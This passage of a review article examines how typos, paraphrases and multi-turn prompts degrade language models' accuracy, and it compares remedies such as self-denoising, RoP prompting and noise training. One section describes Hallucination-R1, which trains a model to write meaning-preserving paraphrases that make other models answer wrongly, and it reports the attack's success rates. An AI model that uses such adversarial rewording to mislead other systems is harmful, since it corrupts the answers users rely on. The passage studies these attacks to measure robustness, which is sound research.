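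As a rough estimate, if each problem contains two numbers of two or more digits and each number has a 10% chance of being altered, at least one changes in 19% of problems. GPT-5.4 lost 15 points without reasoning and GPT-4o lost 20 with reasoning, so much of their loss could come from problems that no longer had the same answer. The 33% is good evidence that the smaller models also had trouble with misspelled words, but there is no such figure for the commercial models. The commercial models' losses on the other three benchmarks, which depend much less on numbers, are better evidence of how typos affect them.

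### Attention diversion

At each step, a language model assigns weights, called attention, to the tokens it has read so far. Zhu and colleagues propose that a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, which then draw attention away from the rest of the question. They measured the share of attention that went to the damaged words in the open models, using the real attention weights, unlike the 2023 PromptBench analysis. With swapped letters in 10% of words, the share was 31% in Qwen3.5-9B, which is clearly disproportionate, and 10% in Llama 3.1 8B, about what an even spread would give. Llama's accuracy also fell a great deal, however.

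To find out whether the attention itself does the damage, they ran damaged problems through the models while restoring parts of the computation from the clean version. They measured how much of the lost accuracy each repair recovered:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{repaired}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{damaged}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{damaged}}}$$

In Llama, restoring only the attention made accuracy worse, with a recovery of -41%. Restoring only the token representations recovered 56%, and restoring both recovered 71%. Two of the other three models also did best with both, while Qwen's results were too uncertain to interpret. This pattern makes sense if attention determines which positions the model draws on and the token representations carry the content at those positions, since attending to the right position doesn't help if the model still can't read the word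 there.

Another experiment suggests that diverted attention often does no harm. The researchers took arithmetic problems containing irrelevant sentences, from the set that Shi and colleagues built in 2023, and damaged either the relevant text or an equally long piece of the irrelevant text. Attention shifted in both cases. Accuracy fell by 21 points when the relevant text was damaged and by 2.5 points, which could be chance, when the irrelevant text was. Accuracy evidently depends mostly on whether the model can still get the information it needs, from the damaged word or from somewhere else.

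The broken tokens don't fully explain the damage either. Llama 3.3 70B scored 95% on 100 clean GSM8K problems and 79% with swapped letters. It scored 91% with the kind of errors that text-scanning software makes, even though these broke up the words more. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these errors produce more familiar pieces.

The control for length is also weaker than the paper implies. On 500 problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.2% with wrong keys and 66.2% with harmless extra words that made the prompt equally long, a difference well within chance. With swapped letters it scored higher, at 68.2%. Wrong keys lowered the model's score by only 5 points in this experiment, but by 18 points in the main results, on the same benchmark and at the same rate of typos, and by 38 in a further experiment with 100 problems. The paper notes that its experiments used different samples and prompts, but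 losses this far apart make any single figure hard to rely on.

### Comparing generations of models

Scores from 2023 and 2026 are rarely comparable. GPT-4 lost less than a point on film reviews with ordinary typos, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4 points on multiple-choice questions with half the words mistyped. The tasks and the amount of noise can easily account for the difference. Comparing older and newer models within one study is safer.

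Zhu and colleagues' results can be used to compare GPT-4o, from 2024, with GPT-5.4, from 2026. GPT-4o's score fell by 8.0 points when the questions contained wrong-key typos and by 6.0 when they contained swapped letters. For GPT-5.4 without reasoning, the drops were 9.3 and 5.0 points. With 400 items in all, the differences between the models could be due to chance, so there is no sign that the newer model degrades less. GPT-5.4 still answered slightly more of the damaged questions correctly, because it scored higher on the undamaged ones.

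In Brittlebench, larger models were somewhat more robust. Typos lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 12% from its clean score and Qwen3-32B's by 9%. Llama 3.1's score fell by 21% with 8 billion parameters and by 11% with 70 billion. Claude Opus 4.5 lost the least, at 5%. Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model of the same size as Llama 3.1 70B, was no better with typos. But it lost only 1 point when the researchers added a persona, compared with 5 for Llama 3.1 70B, so newer training may have helped with some changes more than others.

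Newer models have a clearer advantage when someone rewords a factual question. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but lead another model to answer it wrongly. They counted only questions that the tested model had answered correctly in their original form. These are the results for the SimpleQuestions dataset, using the stronger of their two paraphrasing models:

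| Model | Wrong after one paraphrase (%) | Wrong after at least one of five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40 | 51 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 26 |

On two other datasets, GPT-5 got 6% to 8% of questions wrong after one paraphrase, and 15% to 18% wrong on at least one of five paraphrases. It was much more stable than the other models, but a user who tried several wordings would still sometimes get a wrong answer to a question GPT-5 could answer.

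These figures are much larger than the losses from paraphrases in Brittlebench, partly because Yu and colleagues trained their paraphraser to cause errors. They are also attack success rates, which don't subtract the questions a model gets right only after paraphrasing. Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the question. The same language model, DeepSeek-V3, checked during training whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, so the paraphraser could have learned to get altered questions past it. GPT-5's low error rate suggests that most of the paraphrases were still answerable.

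### Conversations over several turns

All these tests put the whole question in one message, but people often begin with a vague request and add the details later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) comes closest to testing this behavior. It splits instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces called shards. The first shard gives the general aim, and each later one adds a single detail. A simulated user reveals the shards over the course of a conversation.

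A user might start with "I need a flight to New York", then add that they are leaving from San Jose, want to arrive before noon and can spend $300. By the end the assistant has the same information as if the user had written it all at once, so the right answer is the same.

Scores averaged 39% lower across six tasks than with the original single message. When the models received all the shards together in one message, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording can't explain most of the loss. The models' best attempts got only a little worse, but results varied much more between repeated conversations. In a typical failure, a model answers too early, fills in the missing details with assumptions, and keeps those assumptions after the user has said something different.

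This is a broader test than adding typos, because the early messages lack information. It partly measures whether a model asks a question or waits, as a good assistant would. The simulated users were also more orderly than real ones, who misspell things, change their minds and notice when the assistant has misunderstood. The paper dates from May 2025, so its figures describe an earlier generation of models than those of late 2026.

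### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The prompts use text or text and images. One is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

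The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Each of the five models got at least one attempt right in every family, so they were able to answer correctly but didn't do so reliably.

Independent errors would account for most of the drop from about 97% to 86%. A model with an independent 96% chance of answering each prompt correctly would get four in a row right 85% of the time, and one with a 98% chance would do so 92% of the time. The result shows that the models' occasional errors are spread over many families instead of being concentrated in a few that they always fail. It doesn't show that changing a question made the models worse at it. The scattered errors are still a problem for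 a user who asks such questions all day, because there is no obvious type of question to avoid.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. A variant with different objects can have a different correct answer, which makes it a new question rather than a perturbation. The exam is good evidence that the best models of late 2026 still make unpredictable mistakes on easy questions, mostly about pictures, but it doesn't measure how well they read a message full of typos.

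## What reduces the damage

Newer models still lose accuracy to typos. People who run services on them can repair the text before the model answers, change the prompt around it, combine several answers, or train the model on noisy text. Training requires access to the model's weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning. The other remedies also work with closed models.

### Letting the model repair its instruction

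Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, compared several remedies for damaged instructions. In self-denoising, the model repairs the instruction before using it:

1. The developer puts the damaged instruction into a fixed prompt, which asks for the undamaged version, lists words to leave alone and shows three examples of repairs.
2. The model writes a repaired instruction.
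3. In the iterative version, the model receives its own repair and tries again, stopping when nothing changes or after five rounds.
4. The model applies the final instruction to every item.

The researchers took instructions for three GLUE tasks and searched for the typos (DeepWordBug) and word replacements (TextFooler) that lowered performance the most. The table gives performance drop rates, so lower is better.

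| Remedy | Typos | Replaced words | Llama 3 8B | Flan-T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.077 | 0.174 | 0.192 | 0.059 |
| Self-denoising, one round | 0.016 | 0.130 | 0.122 | 0.025 |
| Self-denoising, iterative | 0.015 | 0.125 | 0.119 | 0.021 |
| Iterative, with a fine-tuned corrector | 0.030 | 0.072 | 0.082 | 0.021 |
| Vote over five repaired instructions | 0.037 | 0.130 | 0.142 | 0.026 |
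| Representation alignment | 0.053 | 0.113 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Perplexity smoothing | 0.110 | 0.182 | 0.214 | 0.078 |

Iterative self-denoising removed about 80% of the loss from typos but only 28% of the loss from replaced words. A misspelled word usually has one obvious correction. When TextFooler turns "Evaluate the sentiment" into "Estimating the emotion", every word is correctly spelled, so the model has few clues to the original wording.

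Fine-tuning the corrector on 2,882 pairs of damaged and clean texts made it much better at handling replaced words but worse at handling typos. Representation alignment used the same pairs to train the model so that its internal state after a damaged instruction resembled its state after the clean one. Perplexity smoothing, which replaced up to ten important words with alternatives to which GPT-2 assigned higher probability, increased the damage, presumably because the most probable wording is often not what the developer meant.

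The search for adversarial prompts apparently targeted models with no remedy in place. Rewording an instruction might therefore undo some of the damage by luck, just as adversarial prompts from 2023 lost much of their effect on a different model. Perplexity smoothing shows that rewording alone isn't enough, but a stricter test would repeat the search with the remedy in place.

Self-denoising takes little computation here because the model repairs an instruction once and reuses it for thousands of items. It also barely lowered accuracy on clean instructions, from 80.1% to 80.0%. But a developer can proofread an instruction, so repair would be more useful for users' messages. Agrawal and colleagues did not test it on those, and it needs at least one extra model call per message.

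### When a correction introduces an error

Suppose a hotel receives the message "Book a room in Lodnon for Ms Jonson". A corrector may return "Book a room in London for Ms Johnson", which fixes the city but puts the booking under the wrong name.

This can happen even if the corrector guesses as well as possible. Given the typed text $x'$, the best guess is the intended text $x$ that maximises

$$P(x)\times P(x'\mid x)$$

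The first factor is how common the intended text is, and the second is how likely someone who meant it would be to type $x'$. Suppose Johnson is 100 times as common as Jonson and 2% of Johnsons leave out the "h". For every Jonson who types the name correctly, two Johnsons mistype theirs. Changing "Jonson" to "Johnson" is then right two times out of three but wrong for every customer called Jonson. A list of protected words helps only if somebody knows the name in advance. A booking system could check the name against its customer records or ask the customer.

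Ordinary spellcheckers are more prone to such mistakes because they ignore the rest of the sentence. Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, tried one that replaces an unknown word with the most common dictionary word within two edits. With this spellchecker, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on arithmetic problems with scrambled or changed letters rose from 87.0% to 92.1% on one dataset and fell from 89.2% to 86.4% on another.

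### Correction followed by guidance

Robustness of Prompting (RoP) has two stages, error correction and guidance. In the first, GPT-4o receives pairs of noisy and clean questions and writes an instruction for turning the noisy version into the clean one. A model then uses that instruction to rewrite each incoming question. In the second, GPT-4o receives corrected questions with their answers and writes an instruction for solving them. The answering model receives this instruction along with the corrected question.

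These are GPT-3.5-turbo's average accuracies on six arithmetic datasets. With a plain prompt and clean questions, it scored 84.3%.

| Noise | Plain prompt | Examples solved step by step | RoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or changed letters | 77.5 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Look-alike characters | 76.0 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| Words out of order | 78.4 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| Words that sound alike | 72.2 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
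| Irrelevant sentence | 58.9 | 58.4 | 74.0 |

Irrelevant sentences did the most damage, lowering accuracy from 84.3% to 58.9%, and RoP recovered 15 of those 25 points. For the other kinds of noise, solved examples alone produced more than half of RoP's improvement.

Some of RoP's improvement may come from its being a better prompt in general, which can raise scores on clean questions too. Mu and colleagues don't report RoP's scores on clean questions, but on one dataset it scored 95.0% with scrambled letters, higher than the plain prompt's 90.5% on clean questions.

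The ablation removed one stage at a time and covered three datasets and two kinds of noise. It did not include irrelevant sentences, where RoP helped most. The table shows averages across the datasets.

| Set-up | Scrambled or changed letters | Words that sound alike |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 72.1 | 68.9 |
| Correction only | 76.5 | 73.2 |
| Guidance only | 71.9 | 70.5 |
| Both stages | 77.4 | 76.6 |
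| Correct and answer in one reply | 68.7 | 69.7 |

Most of the improvement came from correcting the input, which had to be done in a separate step before answering. With scrambled letters, asking the model to correct and answer in one reply was worse than not correcting at all. Guidance added less than a percentage point for scrambled letters, and even that gain is doubtful, because RoP scores 73.9% on GSM8K in the ablation but 72.9% in the main results, below the 73.8% for correction alone.

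GPT-4o may have done the rewriting as well as supplying instructions, since the paper gives it as an example of a model that does the rewriting. When GPT-3.5-turbo replaced GPT-4o, RoP's average gain on three datasets fell from 6.3 points to 3.7, and for irrelevant sentences it fell from 3.7 points to 0.7.

Stronger models had less damage to repair. The next table shows averages across the five kinds of noise on AQUA, a set of 254 multiple-choice math questions.

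| Model | Clean, plain prompt | Noisy, plain prompt | Noisy, RoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.0 | 56.6 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 75.5 | 79.0 |
| o1-mini | 83.5 | 82.7 | 84.1 |
| o3-mini | 85.4 | 83.1 | 85.4 |

The gains of 1 to 2 points for o1-mini and o3-mini, which reason at length before replying, could be due to chance because there were so few questions. RoP scored slightly lower than the plain prompt in three of the 15 combinations of a newer model and a type of noise.

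RoP lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's score from 74.8% to 70.8% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, when irrelevant sentences were added. RoP's instruction for correcting this kind of noise, at least in the version printed for AQUA, is to remove extraneous details. When the question is short, the model may remove something it needs to answer it.

RoP used 1.7 to 3.0 times as many tokens per question as the plain prompt. Between a third and a half of its tokens were used to write the instructions, which is done only once, and the paper averages those tokens over just 254 questions. Without them, RoP would use between 0.95 and 1.9 times as many tokens as the plain prompt. The low figure is for irrelevant sentences, where correction shortens the problem. Users would still have to wait for two replies in succession.

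### Examples, restricted answers and votes

The simplest change to a prompt is to add worked examples. *POSIX* (2024) reports that even one example made models much less sensitive to variations in the prompt, and that a second or third helped little more. *ProSA* (2024) found that larger models benefited more as the number of examples grew. In 2023, noisy examples had also helped ChatGPT fill slots in misspelled sentences.

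The results of Romanou and colleagues are less consistent. Worked examples reduced the loss from typos by 1 to 3 points for the three Llama models and hardly changed it for the two smaller Qwen models, but for Qwen3-32B the loss grew from 7.5 points to 18.3. The smaller loss is misleading for Llama 3.1 8B. It shrank only because the model's clean score fell from 43% to 33% with examples, and the model also did worse on misspelled questions with examples than without. Examples also lengthen every prompt, which raises the cost of each request.

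If noise mainly stops a model from giving a usable answer, restricting its output can help. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) tests such a restriction on CommonsenseQA. Noise lowered Llama 3.2 3B's score from 62% to 34% and Gemma 3 1B's from 43% to zero. A score of zero on multiple-choice questions suggests that the model was not choosing an option. Changing the prompt alone did little, but adding the restriction to the changed prompt brought the scores back up to 56% and just over 40%, respectively. This method suits tasks with a fixed list of answers and is of little use for open conversation.

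Ensembling combines the answers from several versions of a prompt, often by majority vote. If a model has an independent chance $p$ of answering each of five versions correctly, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{5-k}$$

If a model has probability $p$ of answering each of five versions of a question correctly, independently of the others, most of its answers will be correct 94% of the time when $p$ is 80%, but only 32% of the time when $p$ is 40%. Majority voting therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. Voting doesn't help if all the versions lead to the same mistake, as they would if every one contained "Johnson".

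Agrawal and colleagues had the model write five repaired versions of each instruction, with some randomness, and took a vote among the answers. This removed 33% of the loss, while a single repair without randomness removed 42% and required only one answer per item instead of five. *Mind Your Format* (2024) reports that combining five prompt templates raised accuracy for every model tested on film reviews. Small ensembles were sometimes unstable, because one bad template has more influence when there are few.

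### Longer reasoning

Romanou and colleagues also tested whether writing out its reasoning makes Claude Opus 4.5 more robust to noise. Over 83,870 questions, reasoning changed 4.1% of the answers from wrong to right and 1.7% from right to wrong. But it improved accuracy on clean questions almost as much as on noisy ones, so it reduced the loss from noise by only 0.4 percentage points, or about one error per 250 questions.

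A language model graded the reasoning slightly lower when the questions were noisy, and better reasoning tended to accompany correct answers. The researchers conclude that reasoning protects against noise mainly when the noise hasn't disrupted the reasoning. That fits the results, although a hard question could also cause both poor reasoning and a wrong answer. Reasoning is worth its extra tokens mainly because it improves accuracy, and much less because it improves robustness.

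### Training on noise

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, argue for training because a separate correction step costs time on every request and passes its mistakes on to the model. They paired clean instructions with noisy versions and trained models with a method called CoIPO. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{KL}(p_{\text{noisy}}\,\|\,p_{\text{clean}})-\text{KL}(p_{\text{noisy}}\,\|\,p_{\text{other}})$$

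KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The sets compared here are the model's probabilities for the tokens of the correct answer, given the noisy instruction, its clean version, or a clean instruction for another task. Training makes the noisy and clean predictions more similar and the unrelated one less similar to them.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on the noisy instructions in the ordinary way. Each cell shows average accuracy on five GLUE tasks, first with clean instructions, then with noisy ones.

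| Model | Before training | Ordinary training on noise | CoIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (Alpaca) | 55.1 → 44.5 | 57.3 → 54.1 | 67.0 → 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.3 → 71.5 | 77.9 → 76.6 | 83.9 → 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.2 → 79.5 | 84.2 → 84.0 | 85.4 → 84.9 |

Ordinary training on noisy instructions removed most of the accuracy loss, and nearly all of it for the largest model. CoIPO's main advantage was higher accuracy on both clean and noisy instructions. It had mixed effects on other abilities. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on clean GSM8K problems rose from 70% to 74%, while the share of programming problems solved fell from 36% to 33%.

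Training looks less effective when the test differs from the training data. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on several wordings of 48 datasets, then tested them on 11 datasets with kinds of task absent from the training data. For the two smallest models, using only one wording in each training batch gave the best results. For Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the score with the worst wording from 0.21 to 0.36, on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. But with every method they tried, the gap between the best and worst wordings remained large, at 40% to 57% of performance. On Llama 3.1 8B, several methods lowered the score with the worst wording.

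More elaborate methods rarely did better. One of them, CoIN, trains a model to give equivalent prompts similar representations and different prompts dissimilar ones. It did so when the correct answer was attached to the prompt, as in training, but the effect almost disappeared when the model had only the prompt, as it does in use. CoIPO also compares predictions with the correct answer attached, so it could have the same weakness, though Sadrieh and Štefánik did not test it.

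Longer outputs need a different training signal, because a summary can stay mostly the same while one crucial fact changes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, divide the summaries of a clean and a noisy article into segments, match them up and measure how far the meaning of each segment $u$ has drifted, $d_u$. Their training penalises

$$\bar{d}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(e^{\beta d_1}+e^{\beta d_2}+\dots+e^{\beta d_U}\right)$$

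where $U$ is the number of segments and $\bar{d}$ is their average drift. The second term gives extra weight to the segments that drift most, more so when $\beta$ is large. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, and added a penalty to keep those matrices small.

The results are mixed. For BART on news articles, the average loss in score was 0.1% with the method and 0.6% with SMART, an older training method, so both were very stable. For Mistral-7B on biomedical articles, the average loss fell from 12% to 7%, but the meaning of the summaries changed slightly more than with SMART. The method failed with T5 when biomedical articles contained typos. The summaries changed very little, but their score fell by 32%, compared with 5% for SMART. Li and colleagues suggest that valid rewording may explain part of such losses, but this is hard to accept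 here because only about 8% of the words changed.

Worked examples and corrections add to the cost of every request, while training does not. But the developer has to pay for training again after switching to a new model.

### Noise that a remedy was not built for

Few of these tests used noise that the method had not been prepared for. Among the repair methods, self-denoising without fine-tuning came closest to being tested this way. The examples in its prompt contain only replaced words, such as "condemns" for "sentences", yet it worked best on typos. The fine-tuned corrector had trained on attacks from both programs used in its test. RoP had a separate correction instruction for each kind of noise, but a real service doesn't know in advance whether a message contains typos or an irrelevant sentence.

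Yang and colleagues trained and tested on the same broad kinds of noise. Li and colleagues tested their summarisers on new datasets, where the method did better than SMART, but kept the kinds of noise the same. EnCo, the 2024 method for dialogue with a knowledge graph, had a similar advantage because one model wrote both its training and test paraphrases. Gupta and colleagues found that training RoBERTa on altered numbers made it worse at handling typos, which is a reason to test these methods on kinds of noise they weren't trained on.

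A message can also contain several kinds of noise at once. When Romanou and colleagues applied two perturbations in succession, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU fell by up to about 45%, far more than with either alone. Li and colleagues combined typos with deleted words, but the other studies of remedies applied one kind of noise at a time.
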